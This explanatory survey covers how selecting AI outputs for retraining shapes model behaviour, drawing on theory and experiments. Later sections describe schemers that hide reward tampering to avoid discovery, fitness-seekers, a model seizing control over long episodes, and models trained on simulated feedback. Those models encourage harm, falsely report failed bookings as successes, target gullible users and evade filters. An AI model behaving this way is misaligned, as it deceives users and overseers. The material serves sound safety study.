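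A smaller amount of reference data can be enough to keep the disposition rare. While it is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 1.05 times the fraction of the training data that comes from selected outputs. The disposition spreads when that product is above 1, which happens when reference data make up less than about 4.8% of the total.

| Reference data in each round | Where the disposition settles |
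|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 79% |
| none | 100% |

Stronger selection raises these levels. Even with half reference data, the disposition settles at 7.3% if the filter keeps outputs that show it twice as often as others, and at 45% if the filter keeps them ten times as often.

The reference data also have to be independent of the model. If a developer uses fresh web text in which the disposition is as common as in the latest model, the text no longer pulls the share back to 1%. It only dilutes the selected outputs, so the disposition still reaches half of all outputs, but after nearly 190 rounds instead of 95.

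Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive a general formula for the resting point when the pool of candidates is very large, which also gives 1.05% for this example. Their model includes raters who differ and sometimes choose inconsistently. For a small pool of K candidates, their proof that the loop settles requires reference data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, which is 75% for a choice among four images. Nobody has yet shown whether the loop always settles below that level.

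They also show that the loop is fragile without reference data. Suppose users like A very slightly more than B. If the loop runs long enough, the model will produce only A. If a tiny change in the reward puts B ahead instead, the same loop from the same starting model will end with only B. With enough reference data, a small change in the reward changes the result only slightly. This matters in practice because no reward signal measures exactly what its designers want, and without reference data, a negligible error in the reward can completely reverse the result.

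### When people want different things

So far every chooser has had the same preferences. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), two groups with different preferences choose the outputs. A fraction q of the choices follow one group's reward, and the rest follow the other's. If each group strongly prefers its own kind of output, the model keeps producing both kinds, in proportions close to q and 1 − q, rather than collapsing onto one.

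Whether a minority's favourite output survives depends on how strong the preferences are. With only two outputs and a large pool of candidates, if each group favours its own output by a factor of R, an output survives only if its supporters make more than 1/(R + 1) of the picks. When R is 10, the favourite of a 30% minority remains at about 26% of outputs. When R is 1.05, as in the example above, the threshold is 48.8%, so even the favourite of a 45% minority disappears. Many preferences about style or choice of library are probably closer to the second case, where a small majority can end up deciding for everyone.

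Experiments on images by Falahati and colleagues point to the same conclusion. The researchers measured the variety of objects in the images by entropy, which is zero when every image shows the same kind of object. With two equally weighted preferences, entropy ended at 1.10. It ended at 0.79 when the weights were 40 to 60, and at 0.04 when they were 30 to 70, almost as low as with a single preference. Adding more equally weighted preferences raised entropy, which reached 1.69 with five.

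For both outputs to survive, the groups must also choose separately. If a developer selects by the average of their rewards, there is again a single reward, and the output with the highest average wins. The same happens if one party filters what another has already selected. *The Alignment Game* (2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner picks outputs for training and the public then picks among the new model's outputs. With many candidates, the factors by which the two filters reweight outputs multiply, so together the filters act like one chooser whose reward is the sum of both.

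Some raters may choose at random or try to do damage. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Random choices weaken selection. If half of the raters in the 5% example chose at random, the advantage would fall to about 2.5%. If hostile raters keep outputs with the disposition half as often as other outputs, they need to be only 9% of all raters to cancel the mild preference of the rest while the disposition is rare.

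The condition Wei and Zhang derive is again a covariance. Genuine users' average reward keeps rising if outputs that appeal to the hostile raters also tend to appeal to genuine users, but it may fall or oscillate if the two groups have opposite tastes. Mixing in real data does not restore the guarantee, because it limits how far a model can move without correcting the direction in which the selected data push it.

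Models also train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, each trained on real data, its own outputs and the other's outputs. Their training converges if every round includes enough real data. But giving one model more human-selected data can make the final result worse by the standard used to select the data. This cannot happen in the corresponding theory for a single model.

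Their smallest example describes a text model's output by two numbers, and users care only about the first. The selected data push the first number up by 1 and the second down by 1. But the text model and an image model influence each other, and through this loop the push on the second number lowers the first by 1.5. Overall, the first number falls by 0.5. The example is flawed because the two models influence each other so strongly that repeated retraining would move them away from the balance point where this calculation applies.

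A larger simulation by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. When the models influenced each other weakly, more human selection for one of them improved both. When they influenced each other strongly, more selection still improved that model but made the other worse. A company that tests only its own model would miss the harm to the other.

### Settling at a point that is not the best

Selection usually improves whatever it rewards, but it can settle on a worse option if the model's choices affect how well each option works. Suppose 90% of projects that use library A survive, however common A is. Library B improves with use because its users report bugs, so its survival rate is 80% plus 15 percentage points times its share of projects. If every project used B, 95% would survive. But at a 45% share, only about 87% of B's projects survive, so a developer who trains the next model on code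 from surviving projects will teach it to use B less. B's survival rate then falls further, and repeated retraining ends with every project using A and 90% surviving. B takes over only if it starts with more than two-thirds of projects.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

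Their coin example shows the difference. A forecaster predicts that one kind of coin lands heads with probability ½ + θ and another kind with probability ½ − θ. The true probabilities are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ, so a more extreme forecast makes the coins more lopsided. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a forecaster who starts at θ = 0 and refits to the latest flips moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At 0.25, the forecasts match the true probabilities and have an average squared error of 0.1875.

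The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, where the error is 0.183. The forecasts there are too extreme, giving the first kind of coin an 83% chance of heads when the true chance is 77%. Their error is still lower overall because they have made the coins easier to predict.

Retraining may also fail to settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, as if a traffic warning always cleared the road. The forecast then switches between 0 and 1 at each refit, forever, even though a constant forecast of ½ would have the lowest error.

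Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Under related conditions, the stable point is also close to the optimum. Large neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, so these guarantees don't transfer to language models. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) warns that stable solutions can be drastically worse than the best ones. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining usually finds a stable point quickly if the data respond smoothly, but reaching the optimum requires much stronger assumptions.

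In the coin example, missing the optimum is arguably good. Each refit treats the latest flips as fixed, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the coins more lopsided and stops at the honest forecast. A training method that rewarded the forecaster for its effect on later flips would push it towards 0.33, where it scores better because its forecast has changed the coins.

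## Which outcomes a training signal can reward

In the coin example, repeated refitting leads the forecaster to 0.25. Suppose instead that a company runs a hundred forecasters with slightly different values of θ, gives each one its own coins, and regularly replaces the least accurate forecasters with copies of the most accurate. Since errors are lower nearer 0.33, the average θ moves past 0.25 toward 0.33. The coins respond to forecasts as before and error is measured the same way, but the company now compares forecasters that have each changed their own coins.

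Credit is the share of a reward that a training method assigns to a particular output or model. A training loop can select for an outcome only if its records link differences in that outcome to differences between the outputs or models it compares. Developers of a deployed assistant can compare different conversations or different variants of the model. It is harder to assign credit for the combined effect of all copies, because there is usually only one world to observe and no other to compare it with.

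### Credit for one response

A rollout is a complete response or sequence of actions that a model produces during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has the model write several rollouts for the same prompt and then computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the coding assistant writes eight solutions. Six pass their tests and receive a reward of 1, and two fail and receive 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, as *F-GRPO* (2026) points out. The same happens if all eight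 fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that only the spread of rewards within a group matters, however many rollouts were wrong.

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every token, or piece of text, in a rollout the same advantage, so it can't single out the tokens responsible for the result. If the grader rewards clear comments, and solutions that use library A tend to have clearer comments, training will also reinforce the use of A.

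If all eight rewards rise by 10, their average also rises by 10 and their standard deviation stays the same, so no advantage changes. Anything that raises all the rewards equally therefore has no effect on training. In simpler methods that don't subtract the average, a constant bonus pushes up the probability of whatever the model happened to write, but over many samples these pushes cancel out and leave only noise.

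### An effect that a million copies share

Suppose a million copies of the assistant each complete one project, and 55% of the projects use A. A's maintainers also run a free service that scans all public code for security faults, and the service gets better as A spreads. Everyone benefits from this, including people whose projects use library B. But A is slightly harder to use, which costs its own users something. If a is A's share of all projects, the chance of a thumbs-up is

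- 0.58 + 0.2a for a project that uses A
- 0.60 + 0.2a for a project that uses B.

If every project used A, 78% of users would click thumbs-up. If every project used B, only 60% would. At A's current share of 55%, 69% of A's users and 71% of B's users do. A developer who trains the next model on the responses with a thumbs-up will reduce A's share to 54.3%. If the developer keeps doing this, each round will favor the better-rated option, but A will eventually disappear and the approval rate will fall to 60%.

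When one copy switches from B to A, A's share rises by a millionth, and every user's chance of clicking thumbs-up rises by 0.0000002. Across a million conversations, this adds up to an expected 0.2 thumbs-ups, ten times the 0.02 by which the switch lowers its own user's chance. But the conversation in which the switch happened receives only a millionth of the gain, along with the whole loss.

The result depends on how many projects share the benefit. Suppose each team of n projects has its own scanning service, which improves as more of the team's projects use A. A project that switches to A then raises its own rating by 0.2/n, which is more than the 0.02 it loses by switching if the team has fewer than ten projects. In teams of five, the same filter would favour A. Training on individual conversations can reward an effect on a user's close colleagues, or on a later part of the same conversation,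 while giving almost no credit for an effect on the world's software.

### Comparing variants

The Price equation, which earlier described selection among single outputs, also has a form for outputs that fall into groups. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the part of the change due to selection as

Cov(W, Z) + average over groups of Cov(w, z).

For the assistant, Z is A's share of a group's outputs, and W is the average number of training examples those outputs contribute, relative to the overall average. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them, where w and z are the same quantities for single outputs. If all the conversations come from one model in one world, there is only one group, so the first term is zero. The scanning service can't shift the second term in A's favour either, because it raises the ratings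 of A and B equally.

Suppose the developer releases two variants, each to half a million users, so that the first term can have an effect. Variant X uses A in 80% of projects and variant Y in 30%, so the overall share is still 55%. The developer again keeps every response with a thumbs-up. If both groups of users rely on the same scanning service, they all get the benefit of a 55% share. If the groups live in two countries with separate services, X's users get the benefit of an 80% share and Y's users get the benefit of a 30% share.

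| Arrangement | Selection between variants | Selection within variants | Change in A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | none | −0.7 points | −0.7 points |
| Two variants, shared service | −0.2 points | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Two variants, separate services | +1.6 points | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |

The difference is larger if the developer releases the variant with the better ratings to everyone. With separate services, X wins by 74.4% to 65.4%, and A's share rises to 80%. With a shared service, Y wins by 70.4% to 69.4%, and A's share falls to 30%. An ordinary A/B test resembles the second case, because both groups of users normally experience the same collective effects. Testing two variants can therefore select for a collective effect only if that effect differs between them.

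Companies could in principle serve as the variants, but their assistants often affect the same public software, so a benefit from one company's model also reaches its rivals' users. Time periods are more promising. Suppose A's share was 30% in spring and 80% in autumn, and the developer pools the conversations from both. Autumn's responses have better ratings and make up more of the training data, so A gains 1.1 points, the same as with two countries. This can happen without anyone planning it. If the developer instead scores each response against the average for its own period, that removes the comparison between periods, and A loses about half a point.

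Selection at this level is slow and noisy. A million conversations from one period provide only one observation of the world in that period, so a company that releases two models a year gets two observations a year. Ratings may also change because of new users or a redesigned product.

The first term of the equation also needs careful reading. Martins and Nomura (2026) warn in *Beyond formal equivalence* that splitting a change into between-group and within-group terms doesn't establish the level at which selection causally acts. In the table's shared-service case, for example, selection between the variants lowers A's share by 0.2 points, although neither variant has a collective effect that the other lacks. X scores worse only because A worsens the outcomes of more of its individual projects.

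In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) argues that groups will look designed for their own success only if something, such as clonality, almost eliminates selection within them. Copies resemble clones, but training on single conversations selects among their outputs, so the resemblance is not enough reason to expect strong collective behaviour. In the example, this selection keeps working against A even when the comparison between countries favours it. A developer who never trained on conversations and only chose between finished variants would remove this selection against A.

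### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested whether training that copies the best learners can reward effects that ordinary training ignores. They call an algorithm's effect on its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. This shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm causes drivers to avoid the crashes it predicts, or a kind of cheating, as when a news recommender improves its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

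In their terms, an incentive to drive readers away is present if doing so would improve the recommender's score. The incentive is revealed if the learning method would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the recommender does drive readers away. A recommender may not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because its network is too small to learn which articles drive away which readers.

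In two very simple tests, a learner that responds to a revealed incentive should have no trouble pursuing it. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance at the next step and will be easy to predict. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error later. It reduces error in the long run if that variance is greater than 0.25.

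The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so its learning rule gives future rewards no weight. The aim is to keep the incentive to invest in the future hidden, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

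Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The measure of performance stayed the same, but large populations now often failed. Failures increased with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying, and with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners.

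Agents failed even when the interval was a single step, which leaves the copying procedure no time to add up later rewards. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because an agent's actions are correlated over time. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it tends to earn more now than a habitual defector. If one of five cooperators switches to defecting, it earns ½ and gets copied, but at the next step it earns −½ and falls behind the others.

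Two control experiments support the distinction between correlation and a longer horizon. In one, an outer learning process maximized the sum of rewards over each interval, and agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. The other used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no weight on the future and no population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, but this required a particular kind of starting point, including an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

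The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment during training. A learner that cooperates then improves the next learner's situation instead of its own, so copying the most successful learners no longer favours cooperation. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning runs ended with mostly cooperative behaviour.

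The result was less clear-cut in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who saw articles they liked came back more often. The experiment compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which here did nothing but copy the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. Over 20 trials, copying raised accuracy faster. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall.

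The simulation's rules guaranteed some of this shift, so the better comparison is between recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training caused more shift than separate training above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive. The pattern also depended on an initially even mix of users and on the user base changing faster than individual interests.

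Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in this simulation, and it slowed learning when there was no copying. Krueger and colleagues believe the method was unsuitable because the copies of the news service diverged, so a recommender moved between them faced users who needed different recommendations. A company that moved model variants between countries or industries would have the same problem.

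The networks were tiny (the news recommender had a single hidden layer of 100 units), and there seems to be no published replication with a large language model. The experiments therefore show that changing what gets compared can reveal an incentive even when the measure of success stays the same, but they give no estimate of how often this happens in commercial training.

### One behaviour, several motivations

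The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, treats an AI model's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might add a familiar library whenever a prompt mentions a web server. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. To predict which patterns will shape behaviour after release, an analyst draws a graph of what each pattern's actions cause, including tests passed, ratings, reward and, finally, the pattern's own influence in the deployed model. The fittest patterns are those whose actions do most to produce that influence.

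Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, summarizes three kinds of motivation that can all lead to nearly the fittest possible behaviour. Suppose the coding assistant's reward depends on passing tests and pleasing a grader, and training has produced a model that does both very well:

- It may have a patchwork of habits, each of which happened to earn reward in some situation.
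- It may be a fitness-seeker, which wants the reward itself or something closely connected with being selected.
- It may be a schemer, which wants something further off, such as A's worldwide spread, and earns reward so that it will be deployed and can work towards that goal.

During training, all three would write the same code. If a bug later let the assistant edit its own score, the fitness-seeker might do so immediately. The schemer might leave the score alone to avoid discovery, and the habits might not cover the situation.

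The limits on which outcomes training can reward therefore don't directly limit a model's motivations. Training on single conversations gives a model practically no advantage for what its million copies achieve together, so A's worldwide spread won't lead training to favour a desire for that spread. But such a desire may survive training if a model that has it also performs well in every conversation.

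Selection is also only one influence on which motivation a model ends up with. Current models often don't earn the highest possible reward, partly because during training they never try some of the cheats that would have earned it. A model's motivation also depends on what pretraining has made easy to learn and on the order in which habits form. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives more weight to pretraining. It proposes that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the assistant's character might explain the model's behaviour in a new situation better than its history of rewards would.

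### Fitness-seeking and the size of an episode

Fitness-seeking comes in several forms, which correspond roughly to different levels of credit. A reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. A conversation may be one episode or contain several, for example if the model does some work and then earns a separate reward for checking it. An episode can also span many conversations if their combined result determines one reward.

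If each of a million copies of a model earns its own reward, a reward-seeking copy has no direct reason to help the others. A copy that monitors another would probably report the other's misconduct, since it earns a reward for reporting. If the developer instead gave all the copies one reward for their joint result, they would have a common interest in that result. Redwood Research worries that a long enough episode might even make seizing control a practical way to secure the reward.

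Competition can also arise within a single GRPO group. If all eight rollouts succeed, each has an advantage of zero. A rollout that succeeded and made the other seven fail would have an advantage of 2.65. Redwood Research's list of possible fitness-seekers therefore includes models that want to do better than other attempts at the same task. Rollouts normally can't interfere with one another, so this incentive has little effect unless they share files or tools.

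A company's choice of which model to release could also favour an influence-seeker, a model that acts to shape the deployed model's behaviour even at the expense of its current reward. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish an influence-seeker from a reward-seeker. The developer truthfully offers a model a high reward for doing something harmful inside an isolated system. A reward-seeker should accept, even if this leads the developer to retrain it, while an influence-seeker should refuse in order to be deployed. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Repeatedly training against failures on such tests may also produce models that are better at hiding the same motivation.

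These are idealized types, and Redwood Research does not regard fitness-seeking as inevitable. It expects real motivations to be mixed, and some mixtures could be safer than a pure fitness-seeker. A model with some good values might act on them once it believes training is over. There is more direct evidence of the behaviour than of the motive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current models write code that only works for the known test cases and play down problems in their work. A collection of separate habits could produce both behaviours without a fitness-seeking motive.

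### Learning after release

The behavioral selection model is easiest to apply when training ends before deployment begins. Critics have asked how it applies to an AI that keeps learning while people use it. One answer is to predict the AI's motivations at a particular moment, taking into account everything that has influenced them by then. The same reasoning still works, but the analyst must know what has happened in deployment as well as in training.

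Copies can also influence one another without any change to their weights. Redwood Research argues that fitness-seeking copies generally have no common goal, but that one copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it on through shared memory or other text that later copies read. The goal might need to arise only once. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. This is a precedent for a trait spreading during deployment, but not for copies working together towards a goal.

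Shared memory can also increase library A's share while the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose one copy saves a note recommending A, and a thousand other copies read it before choosing a library. The note can spread because copies find it and save it again, even if using A earns no extra reward. A developer who tested the model without its memory would miss the change.

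## Experiments on what user feedback rewards

A developer who trains on thumbs-ups rewards anything that makes a response more likely to get one. That could be working code or sound advice, but also flattery or a confident report that a failed task went well. Some researchers have measured which responses people rate highly, without training a model on the ratings. Others have trained models on users' reactions and observed what the models learned, but so far only with simulated users.

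### Ratings of answers that take the user's side

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is an obvious candidate for behavior that earns good ratings without being useful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on it with 1,604 people. Their 2026 version in *Science*, published under the same title, added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, all based in the US.

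In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute adapted from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Some read a reply that endorsed the poster's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

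The table gives the average effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating of | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Their likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Their own rightness in the dispute | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
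| Their willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences in rated quality look small next to the changes in people's judgement, but they are large enough to matter for training. In the live chats, the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the sycophantic chatbot's lead was about a third of a standard deviation. In a random pair of participants, one from each group, the one who used the sycophantic chatbot would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time. Under the simple assumptions of the earlier 5% example, selecting on comparisons like these would raise a disposition's share of outputs from 1% to 50% in fewer than 30 rounds.

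Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many of them apparently thought they were rewarding good advice, so asking raters to value honesty might not get rid of the effect. Participants rated a reply's quality higher when they thought a human had written it, but a sycophantic reply changed their view of the dispute about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

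Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval because readers tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. The ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery, although either would push training in the same direction. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who had been right, so some of the endorsement may have been deserved.

### Ratings of real conversations

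People in an experiment may not rate responses as they would in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude. They looked for cases where Claude might harm users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They call the chance of such harm "disempowerment potential", because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

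Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

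The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. OpenAI added the same kind of signal to GPT-4o's training in April 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations the classifier flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area.

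The ratings looked different when the transcript contained signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief were still rated above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, were rated much lower. This is partly because the classifier often identified these last two kinds by the user's regret, for example over sending a message that Claude had written. The contrast is still informative, because a person who regrets a message knows that something went wrong and can give a thumbs-down, while a person who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to.

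These comparisons are between different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges. People who stay that long may be satisfied for other reasons.

The share of flagged conversations in the rated sample rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The study can't show that selection caused this rise. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. And as models make fewer obvious mistakes, complaints about mistakes become rarer, so personal conversations make up more of the sample.

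Instead of training on raw ratings, developers often train a preference model, which learns from human judgements to score new responses, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more responses barely changed how often the selected response was disempowering. The preference model apparently didn't reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but it didn't penalise disempowering answers either.

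### Sycophancy without user ratings

Models are already sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers think training on user satisfaction has probably contributed to this, but they did not test it.

Huang and Cai (2026) give a reason for caution in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. In most of the 30 series of openly available models they examined, models were already giving in to users before post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training made this more common in some series and less common in others. The study covered 741 saved stages of training. At each stage, Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict on a moral question and had a user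 disagree without offering evidence. They then measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than it did after a neutral remark.

In one model, OLMo-3 7B, the pressure effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, around the time its developers introduced instruction-style text late in pretraining. No users were rating the model's answers then. Post-training largely determined which questions the finished models gave in on, so ratings may still influence where a model is sycophantic even if they didn't cause the sycophancy. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers have to train a model on them and compare it before and after.

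### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which rated its messages. The researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings and used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make responses like the best ones more likely and responses like the worst ones less likely. The updated model then talked to users in the next round.

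The experiment had four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit and gave good ratings to a chatbot that provided it. The model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft.
- **Booking help.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error message. The model learned to report a successful booking, or to talk users out of booking at all.
- **Advice on an action.** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping essential medication. Those who did it enjoyed the experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
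- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The training method only reinforced random variations in the model's answers that happened to please users, with no special way of searching for tricks.

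The advice setting comes closest to the pursuit of an outcome in the world. The model's reward depended on what the user did after receiving advice, and training changed its answers so that more users took the rewarded action. The training method could assign credit for this because the user's action and the later ratings were in the same conversation.

The researchers also let some of the models write private reasoning before answering. A few passages looked like deliberate manipulation, but far more often the models just justified the answer that training had rewarded. This looks more like rationalizing a habit than carrying out a plan, but it also means that a developer who read the reasoning might find nothing alarming.

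The researchers designed these simulated users to give good ratings to bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do the same. It tests whether a model will learn through training to find and exploit such people's weaknesses, even if it has had safety training.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

Most people probably would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded such advice and the rest preferred responsible advice. They also gave the model notes about each user's history and character, as a commercial assistant's memory feature might.

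The model learned to treat the two groups differently. In one demonstration, two users complained in the same words about losing their temper with colleagues and family. The notes described one as independent and the other as gullible. The model encouraged the independent user to look for the causes of his anger. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

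When the reward depends on the user's reaction, the best strategy is to give good advice to the 98% of users with whom it gets the highest reward and to flatter the others, with whom flattery does. How well a model can follow this strategy depends on whether it can tell the two groups apart. In further experiments with equal numbers of each kind of user, models could also learn to tell them apart from small differences in the opening message or from the user's second message, though they made more mistakes in some of these cases.

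A developer who checks average behaviour could easily miss a disposition like this. On a standard test of sycophantic answers, the model from the 2% experiment scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before training. Similarly, in the library example, an assistant could still recommend library A 55% of the time overall after training taught it to recommend A almost always to beginners and rarely to experts.

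### Safeguards with mixed results

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when these data made up 75% of the total, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's test results, and in the therapy setting the score for sycophantic answers fell to 0.06. A developer who relied on that score would have concluded that the model was safer than before.

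In the earlier calculations, a modest amount of reference data was enough to hold a disposition in place, but that data was assumed to cover the same situations as the model's own outputs. A general safety dataset probably contains little that resembles a booking tool with a hidden error, so what the model learns in that situation still depends on the ratings. The selection here was also much stronger than a 5% advantage.

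The second remedy was a veto, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

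In the therapy and political settings, the veto model caught most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking and advice settings, the veto model often failed to recognize the harm. Filtering the booking conversations stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but it then learned to discourage users from booking. When the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a pass to a film festival, the model suggested that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start.

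Blocking one way of getting good ratings led training to another, as in the earlier example of the banned default library. This is a sign of optimization for good ratings rather than a fixed bias.

### Learning every night from reactions

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a loop that ran for much longer. A small language model attempted 30 tasks each day. Each night, a judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and training updated a small add-on to the model's weights using them and some from earlier nights. Kongsilp compared different judges across 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

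Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model does on requests it never trained on. In the first comparison, simulated shoppers knew whether the purchase was right and reacted plainly.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
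| The shopper's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own review of its work | 27 |
| The model's own review plus the shopper's words | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved at first, to an average of 55 by day 7, and then got worse. In the year-long runs, models that reviewed their own work and also saw the shopper's words peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 over the same year.

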